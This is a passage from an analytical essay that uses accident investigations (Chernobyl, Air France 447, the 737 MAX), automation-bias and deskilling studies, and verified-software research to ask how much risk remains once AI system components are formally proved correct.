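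The classification depended on judgment even when both researchers read the same sentence. In 2001 a truck in Arkansas failed to stop at the bottom of a ramp and hit a school bus. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's inability to stop because the brakes were badly maintained and inadequately inspected. One researcher counted this as an error by the driver, an error in maintenance and a failure by the company. The other found no driver error, only faults in maintenance and regulation. Their disagreement about the driver did not show up in the count by report, because maintenance errors also counted as individual errors.

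The count by cause again depended on how finely the researchers divided the causes. In 2002 a bus crashed in New York State after its driver fell asleep, and the NTSB criticized both the bus company and its parent for poor oversight of their drivers. One researcher recorded the two criticisms as two organizational causes among five. Counting them as one would cut the organizations' share of the causes from 40 to 25 percent.

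Holloway and Johnson set their results against the familiar claim that human error accounts for 75 to 80 percent of accidents. *Human Factor Analysis (HFA) Based on a Complex Network*, a paper on gas explosions, still gives 70 to 80 percent for major accidents in high-risk industries. But companies and regulators consist of people, and the same 114 reports can support a very large human share if "human" includes them:

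| Who counts as human | Human share of causes |
|---|---|
| Operators and maintenance workers | 31–32% |
| Also companies and regulators | 81% |
| Also whoever designed, made or looked after the equipment | 97–98% |

The last row follows NACA's reasoning that every defect goes back to somebody's error. The percentages are shares of causes, not of accidents, but the increase from 31 to 81 percent comes entirely from the definition of human error. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because only the 31 percent covers people in roughly the position of an AI system's authorized users, and even that figure includes mechanics.

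### Chernobyl in 1986 and 1992

The change in the official explanation of Chernobyl shows both difficulties, missing evidence and doubtful judgments. On the night of 26 April 1986, the staff of unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine that was running down after losing its steam could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power fell much too low. The operators withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction, but could raise the power to only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 or more. They began the test anyway, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor.

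Soviet officials presented their account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that August. Andronik Petrosyants, a senior nuclear official, blamed "gross violations of operating regulations by the workers", according to Time's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*. The Soviet report conceded some design flaws, but an IAEA analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* said the accident "certainly was human error". In the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the IAEA's safety advisers also attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", whose effects the reactor's design had amplified.

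The same advisory group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), partly because of new evidence about the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully raised there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. With nearly all the rods raised, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power. The advisers thought this was the most likely final step in the accident. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The reactor's chief design engineer told the other plants and said changes would follow, but made none, and the Soviet delegation did not mention the problem in its first account.

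The advisers also found that some of the operators' "violations" had broken no rule. No rule or document at the time prohibited steady running below 700 megawatts or running all eight main pumps at once. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. At low power, normal procedures required the operators to disable one of the automatic shutdowns they had been blamed for disabling. A Soviet commission had reviewed psychological studies of the plant's staff and concluded that the staff were no better or worse than those elsewhere.

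The advisers still considered some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", above all changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong state for it. But they now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the Soviet commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that the first version did not come from ignorance. He said the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, had reviewed 13 scenarios by June 1986 and confirmed only the one involving the rods. The institute then prepared the report that blamed the operators. Steinberg suspects that officials wanted to protect the industry's reputation, and thinks the story lasted because it seemed complete: "The operators broke the rules, so what else is there to say?" This is an example of what Rasmussen described,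 a search that ends when it reaches a familiar explanation.

Steinberg had been a chief engineer at Chernobyl, so this account is not neutral either. Former employees of the plant tend to blame the designers, and Steinberg complains that the designers' institutes still publish accusations against the operators. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was the plant's deputy chief engineer, argues in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that even the revised report is inaccurate.

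Hindsight affects judgments about designers too. The advisers called it "reprehensible" that the rod defect had gone uncorrected for so long. But before the accident, many specialists apparently believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never arise. They were wrong, but their belief would probably have been forgotten if the test had gone well.

The classification of Chernobyl would have shifted some way from operators towards equipment between 1986 and 1992 in a table that separates the two, but it would have stayed entirely human error in a table that also counts the errors of designers and regulators.

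### Human causes and causes beyond proof

Almost every fault is a human error if traced back far enough. Program bugs are perhaps the clearest case, because code does not wear out, so if it is wrong, somebody usually wrote it wrong. Yet a component proof can remove bugs. If a programmer accidentally leaves a way for unapproved drug orders to get through the hospital's gate, the attempt to prove the gate correct will fail until somebody fixes the code. A memory chip can fail without anyone having made an obvious mistake, and the proof does not protect against that because it assumes that the computer runs the program correctly.

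| | Proof can prevent the harm | Beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Human mistake | A programmer leaves a way around the approval check | A pharmacist approves ten times the right quantity |
| No obvious human mistake | Network noise strips the approval from an order, and faulty code would have passed it | A memory chip fails while the gate is running |

Human error therefore includes mistakes that a proof could catch, so a large share of human error in an accident record is weak evidence of how much risk would remain after proofs. In the British control-system incidents that HSE analysed, the mistakes in specification, design and implementation were all human. Far more incidents came from mistakes in the specification, which a proof takes as given, than from mistakes in design and implementation, some of which a proof could have caught.

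Proofs about software might also prevent some mistakes that are attributed to users. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on number-entry errors, warns that when a badly designed system mishandles a user's correction, its log can record the result as what the user asked for. Suppose a pharmacist types 100, then deletes a zero to correct it, but a bug makes the order form ignore the deletion. The log will show an order for 100, and an investigator who trusts it will blame the pharmacist. A proof that the form always carries out deletions would have prevented the error.

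What the proof doesn't cover also depends on what engineers put in the specification. If the hospital adds a quantity limit to the gate's specification and proves the new version, the gate will block the tenfold order, even though the pharmacist will have made the same human error.

It is more useful to ask whether each past accident would still have happened if every component had met its specification. The seaplane crash probably would not have, since a gear with a visible crack was presumably below standard and a sound one would have kept the engine running. Although NACA attributed 75 percent of that accident to the pilot, it would not count among the accidents that remain when every component meets its specification.

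Whether a proof could have helped prevent the Chernobyl accident depends on the specification. The control rods worked as designed, so a proof that they matched their design would have succeeded and the reactor would still have exploded. The reactor fell well short of the Soviet safety standards of the time, so an attempt to prove that it met them would have failed. Someone would still have had to act on that result, and engineers had already known about the problem with the rods for three years.

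## How automation changes the errors people make

Asking whether a past accident would still have happened with sound components assumes that people would have behaved the same way around better machines. The formula for the human share relies on a similar assumption if the human rate *h* is held constant while the machine rate *m* falls. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, first on operators and on students at simulators, and more recently on doctors who use AI. A machine's reliability affects both how closely people watch it and how well they can manage without it.

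### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument on this subject. It deals mainly with process plants in which a computer handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers of such plants may see the operator as unreliable and try to replace them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which can result in an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody planned as a job.

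Automation leaves operators mostly with watching the system and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a computer, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, yet will need more skill than usual, because people take over when something is already wrong.

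Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a process by hand. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Operators also have difficulty monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to abnormal conditions, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they stay attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because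 it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen. Automatic controls may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Simulator sessions and short periods of manual control would help, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

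The paper supports its argument with a handful of earlier studies and does not estimate how large these effects are. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Missed warnings and wrong advice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

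After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When watching the system was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. This suggests that participants missed failures because they were attending to other tasks. The experiment does not directly show that people watch a more reliable machine less carefully, because it mainly compared constant with varying reliability.

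Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a more direct test with 80 students. All of them flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The table shows the average number of errors per student:

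| What the aid did | Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 4.97 (6%) | 16.15 (18%) |
| Said nothing | 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| **Total** | **100** | **11.33** | **16.32** |

The aid reduced errors by about 30 percent overall, but it also introduced errors that students without it hardly ever made, or could not make. Only one student with the aid resisted all six pieces of wrong advice, and 23 percent followed every one. Researchers call this tendency *automation bias*, which includes missing a problem because the machine has not flagged it and following the machine's advice despite contradictory information.

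The percentages for the first two rows are not strictly comparable. Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as a success, even a wrong one, but counted responses to the 88 ordinary events only if they were correct. The totals also favour the students without the aid, who seem to have received full credit for the six events with wrong advice.

Students with the aid put its accuracy at about 82 percent, below the true figure of 94 percent, so blind trust does not explain the results well. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and leads employers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. One cause may be a reasonable inference. If an aid signals 94 of every 100 events, the absence of a signal is good evidence that nothing has happened, and a busy person may sensibly look elsewhere.

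Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment, which Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, as a warning about cockpit design. Students at a desk are a poor substitute for airline crews, but according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

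Doctors can also follow wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, bad advice from an AI model misled physicians who had training in how such systems work.

Sánchez also reports a trial in which doctors probably relied on AI too little. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model far behind today's best, scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it and 92 percent for the model alone. A person using a good model may therefore perform worse than the model alone, and an investigator could classify the resulting errors as human error.

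### Skills that fade

Pilots are the best-studied case of skill loss. Lowy (2011), in *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill*, reported that safety officials expected more fatal crashes as pilots lost their hands-on instincts. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, describes a simulator study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence.

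Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, distinguished hand skills from reasoning skills. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with various systems switched off. Their handling of the controls was rusty but mostly sound. They did much worse when they had to keep track of the route themselves. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon an approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

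The pilots had even more trouble when instruments failed and the usual warnings did not appear. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 of 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. A stall is a sudden loss of lift caused by flying with the nose too high for the speed. Half the pilots set off the warning four or more times before they solved the problem.

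Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that skills survive if pilots follow what the automation is doing, though pilots with weaker skills might also be more likely to lose interest. The study has no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so some of these weaknesses may predate automated cockpits. The co-pilot in the simulator also had instructions not to point out problems, whereas a real one would have.

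*Flying the Needles* (2016) found clearer signs of decline in manual flying skills among 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies may be consistent, because Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation and would have missed a modest loss of precision.

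Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera may lose skill in a similar way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used it on some days and switched it off on others. In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations performed without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

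This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Detection of the most advanced adenomas did not change. If the fall is real, it also affects how to interpret trials of the technology. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Where the same doctors worked both with and without AI, a decline in their unaided work could account for part of that gain.

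A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
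|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

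Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore be temporary, more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. If so, it would matter less to a clinic that gives up AI than to one that keeps it and needs its doctors to cope when it breaks down. The effect may also depend on when people start using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better examinations.

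### Mode errors and Air France 447

Automation also makes new mistakes possible. In a *mode error*, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, such as pressing the accelerator to go forward when the car is in reverse. The driver notices at once, but automated equipment can change modes by itself, and the effects may take much longer to appear. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) traces mode errors partly to flaws in computerized devices, which can go unnoticed for years as latent failures.

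Air France flight 447 shows how a change of mode, poor feedback and lack of practice can combine. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law".

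In normal law, the computers limit how far the pilot can raise the nose, so pulling the stick all the way back does not stall the aircraft. Alternate law removes that protection. The co-pilot who was flying pulled back and kept the nose up for most of the remaining flight. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and everyone on board died.

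The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped because the aircraft was flying so slowly that the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The evidence doesn't establish whether the pilot pulled back because he believed normal law would prevent a stall, which would have been a fatal mode error. The other co-pilot read out the change to alternate law within seconds, but nobody can know whether the pilot flying took it in. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, considered other explanations in its 2012 report, including surprise and a mistaken belief that the aircraft was flying too fast. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

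Bainbridge described this situation. The automation handled the routine flying for hours, then handed over at a difficult moment to people with little practice at the task. Like Three Mile Island, the accident required both an equipment fault and a crew mistake.

### Accidents that operators prevent

Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and continued without harm, but their flights do not appear in any table of accident causes. Accident records therefore show how often operators fail to rescue a situation but not how often they succeed.

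Accident records can make operators look like the problem because they omit the failures that operators recover from. Suppose crews recover from 999 of 1,000 serious aircraft malfunctions. If investigators blame the crew for the one crash, human error accounts for 100 percent of crashes. Without crews, all 1,000 malfunctions would have ended in crashes, and human error would have accounted for none of them.

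It is hard to establish how often real crews make such rescues. In 2013, a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration that studied how pilots use flight-path systems reported that pilots frequently reduce risks in ordinary operations and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA later combined worldwide accident figures with the group's estimate that crews deal with a malfunction on about one flight in five. They calculated that pilots managed a malfunction on more than 150,000 flights for each accident attributed to human error.

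That ratio does not measure how many accidents pilots prevented, because most malfunctions are minor and many would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. The calculation also assumes the familiar 80 percent figure for the human share of accidents. But even if only one malfunction in 1,000 would otherwise have caused an accident, pilots would have prevented about 150 accidents for every one attributed to human error.

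*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat variation in what people do as a liability. Training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances that nobody foresaw. This flexibility can lead to rescues or errors, so removing it might prevent some accidents and cause others. Accident records leave out the accidents that people prevent, and also those that machines prevent. For example, Airbus's normal flight-control law must have stopped some pilots from stalling.

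### When the two rates depend on each other

The simple model assumes that people and machines fail independently. Skitka's experiment allows a rough check. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If students with the aid had been equally watchful, they would have missed 0.18 of these events on average. They missed 2.44, more than thirteen times as many, so they were a much weaker backup for the aid than the unaided students' results would suggest. In THERP's formula for two people checking the same work, these figures give a dependence of about 39 percent, between "moderate" and "high".

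Let *f* be the rate of equipment faults that a person has to catch, and *c* the chance that the person fails to catch one. Accidents that require both a fault and a failure to catch it then happen at a rate of *f* × *c*. In the invented airline industry, faults became 97.5 percent rarer and this rate fell from 1.2 to 0.03 per million flights, assuming *c* stayed the same. If crews who seldom met a fault became five times as likely to miss one, the rate would fall only to 0.15, and the recorded human rate would be 0.95 instead of 0.83.

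Making the machine more reliable would still be a large improvement. Accidents of this kind would become more common than at the start only if crews became more than 40 times as likely to miss a fault. That could not happen if they missed more than 1 fault in 40 to begin with, because they would then have to miss more than 100% of faults.

Automation can also change *p*, the rate of accidents that need only a person's mistake. Baker and colleagues thought that better cockpit displays had helped reduce pilots' poor decisions, which would lower *p*. Mode errors raise it. Airline accidents of nearly every kind have become much rarer as cockpits became more automated. The benefits have therefore probably outweighed the new errors in aviation, though they might not in a new field, at least at first.

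Past records are therefore an unreliable guide to the mistakes that will remain once machines improve. The hospital could measure how often its pharmacists catch a bad order from the AI system while the system makes one a week. If a better model made only one a year, the pharmacists would probably catch a smaller share. The hospital could measure the new rate by slipping false orders into the queue, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer that seems to fail too often.

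## What a component proof covers and what it assumes about users

A component proof shows that if the assumptions *A* hold, the component *C* keeps the guarantee *G*. People who use a proved system can still cause harm by making one of the assumptions false or by doing damage that the guarantee doesn't rule out.

Suppose the hospital's AI system fetches patient records through a small program that checks each request against the record's permission list, and an administrator maintains the lists. Programmers could prove that the program opens a record only for people on its list. This proof needs assumptions about the computer but none about the administrator. The hospital wants a stronger guarantee, that only people entitled to see a record can open it. Proving that requires assuming that the administrator put the right names on the lists. If the administrator adds a whole department to one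 patient's list by mistake, forty people with no reason to see the record can open it, and both proofs remain correct.

A nurse who is entitled to see a record could photograph the screen and post the picture. The proof's assumptions would all still hold, and so would the program's guarantee, which covers only who can open the record.

### The risk left over

Say that a loss occurs when the program opens a record for someone who isn't entitled to see it, and let *A* be the assumption that the lists are right. The chance of a loss in a given month is

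P(loss) = P(*A*) · P(loss given *A*) + P(not *A*) · P(loss given not *A*)

The proof makes P(loss given *A*) zero, so only the second term is left. If the lists are wrong in 1 month in 1,000, and wrong lists lead to a loss 1 time in 100, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000 a month. Suppose also that before the proof, bugs in the program caused a loss about once in 10,000 months:

| | Before the proof | After the proof |
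|---|---|---|
| Losses from bugs, per 100,000 months | 10 | 0 |
| Losses from wrong lists, per 100,000 months | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 1 |
| Administrator's share | 9% | 100% |

The proof removes about 91 percent of the risk. Proving the program correct again by another method would not reduce the rest. The hospital could reduce it only by making wrong lists rarer or less damaging. The administrator's share of the losses rises to 100 percent for the same reason that people's share rose in the hypothetical airline industry.

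The 1 in 100 figure is the least certain of these numbers. It might be about right if people come across records by chance, but an employee who goes looking for gaps will find them more often. If wrong lists always led to a loss, the remaining risk would be 1 in 1,000. Real proofs also depend on several assumptions, whose small chances of failure roughly add up. With ten independent assumptions that each fail 1 time in 1,000, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 1 in 100.

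The result also depends on what the hospital counts as a loss. If it counts any harm to a patient, including harm from the hurried pharmacist's tenfold order, a proof about a single program cannot make the first term zero.

### Where verified software has failed

Programmers call software "verified" when a computer has checked a proof of its correctness. In Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the researchers looked for bugs in three verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16:

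| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a test program was always true, so it checked nothing |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proof-finding program crashed, a build tool reported success anyway |
| Code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server read one request as several commands |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers agree, and found none. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. A proved part can break its guarantee only if a programmer makes a mistake and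 the specification or the checking tool has a matching flaw that hides it.

The researchers disabled one system's protection against carrying out the same request twice by changing seven lines of code. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the protection. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to require it. One of the 11 bugs in the table's third row arose in code that a tool had generated from the proved part. That code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof had not covered memory use.

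All 16 bugs came from mistakes by people who wrote specifications, tools or linking code, so they are latent errors in Reason's sense. Requests from outside triggered two of them. In the example in the table, the server used line breaks to separate commands, so someone could add extra commands by putting line breaks inside a request. The study examined code and not people at work, so it provides little evidence about how users' mistakes compare with developers'.

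seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and one of the best-known verified programs. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by its developers, lists what the proofs depend on. The hardware must work, about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and no attached device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing leaks, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. The developers say a short list of assumptions is much easier to check than many thousands of lines of code, and they advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

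Some of these assumptions concern the people who build systems on top of seL4. Drivers for devices with direct access to memory must also be verified, or the proof doesn't apply to the finished system. seL4's developers also list as a known caveat that the security proofs depend on the system being configured correctly, so whoever decides which programs may reach which memory is in the same position as the hospital's administrator.

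### Cheaper proofs, same assumptions

Verification used to take years of expert work, so only a few projects used it. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI can do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

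According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. They show that, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on inputs under 64 megabytes. A library could return the wrong answer and still satisfy this guarantee, unless one of the internal checks caught the error.

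The proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, being free of bugs. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof covering the whole run of one x86 program and says x86 is notably harder to model.

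As proofs become easier to produce, the assumptions account for more of the remaining risk. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who asked an AI to formalize some code and got 16 sets of fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but gets little confidence from hearing that somebody has formally verified a system, since people mean many different things by that claim.

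### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same gap between a component and its surroundings contributed to two airliner crashes. The software behaved largely as Boeing designed it to, but its safety depended on how pilots would respond when it received false data.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when even one sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high it started again five seconds later.

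On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight had a similar fault, with the sensors 59 degrees apart. The crew seem to have found the switches that cut off the tail's motor, but the nose was still too low and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before impact the motor apparently had power again and MCAS acted once more. All 157 people died.

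If Boeing had proved that MCAS met its specification, the proof would probably have been sound, and both aircraft would still have crashed. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines the analysis that Boeing relied on instead. Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and rated the hazard "major", a level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem, could counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the control forces, and would follow a memorized procedure. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also refers to "immediate action" and gives no number of seconds in the passage that the NTSB quotes.

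Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the same false reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, as well as alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on those flights therefore had to pick out the tail's movement amid several warnings that the pilots in the simulator didn't have.

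In the formula, *A* was the assumption that the sensor reading was right, and P(loss given not *A*) was the chance that a crew would fail to recover. Boeing estimated the crew's response under easier conditions than the fault would create. The sensor fault both started MCAS and made it harder to recognize, so the chance of a false reading could not simply be multiplied by the usual chance of a crew's mistake. Human reliability analysts try to correct for this kind of dependence.

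On the aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault and landed safely. They switched off the tail's motor, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. Three flights, two of which crashed, are too few to estimate how often crews would recover. But the NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not match Boeing's assumptions.

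Boeing made the mistaken assumption about pilots, and the FAA accepted it, but a table that listed only the last cause of each accident might count both crashes as pilot error. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the gap between assumed and actual behaviour as the problem. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

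### Can a proof include the users?

Advocates of proofs for AI answer the objection that the proofs don't cover users by proposing guarantees about a system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers build a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect AI to find the proofs and simpler programs to check them. They also want to extend provable rules to hardware and to what machines do in the physical world.

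In this approach, a model of the world can include people. The hospital's engineers might assume that the AI system writes a dangerous order at most 2 times in 10,000 and that a pharmacist approves at most 1 dangerous order in 20. They could then prove that dangerous orders get through at most 1 time in 100,000.

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can be no better than the model connecting those symbols to the world. Dickson expects guarantees about physical systems to cover rough approximations over short periods at best, and thinks the most worrying threats from AI are too complicated to model well enough. People would therefore have to keep inspecting the real system to check that it still matched the model.

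The objection is strong for the pharmacists. The 1 in 20 figure would be a measurement, and it would probably rise as the AI system's mistakes became rarer. If pharmacists missed 41 percent of dangerous orders, the same share that Skitka's students missed of the events their aid failed to announce, such orders would get through 8 times in 100,000, and nothing in the proof would show it.

The engineers could avoid the problem by assuming that pharmacists approve every order. The proof would then give a limit of 2 in 10,000, which is twenty times weaker but no longer depends on anyone's attention. That figure would still have to be measured, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI model writes sensible drug orders. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would not respond to MCAS at all, it could hardly have rated the hazard "major".

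Premise 3, that component proofs don't cover the human causes, is therefore right about proofs that leave users out. A proof that includes users can limit the harm they do if its assumptions about them are true, and the safest assumptions are those that expect the least of users.

### Residual risk in AI safety cases

Developers who write a safety case face the same choice. They can make a strong claim, such as that a system poses no risk of cyberattack, and accept lower confidence in the argument for it, or they can claim only that the chance of a certain amount of harm is below some figure, and have more confidence in that (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). Most AI safety cases state the main claim without a number, for instance that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

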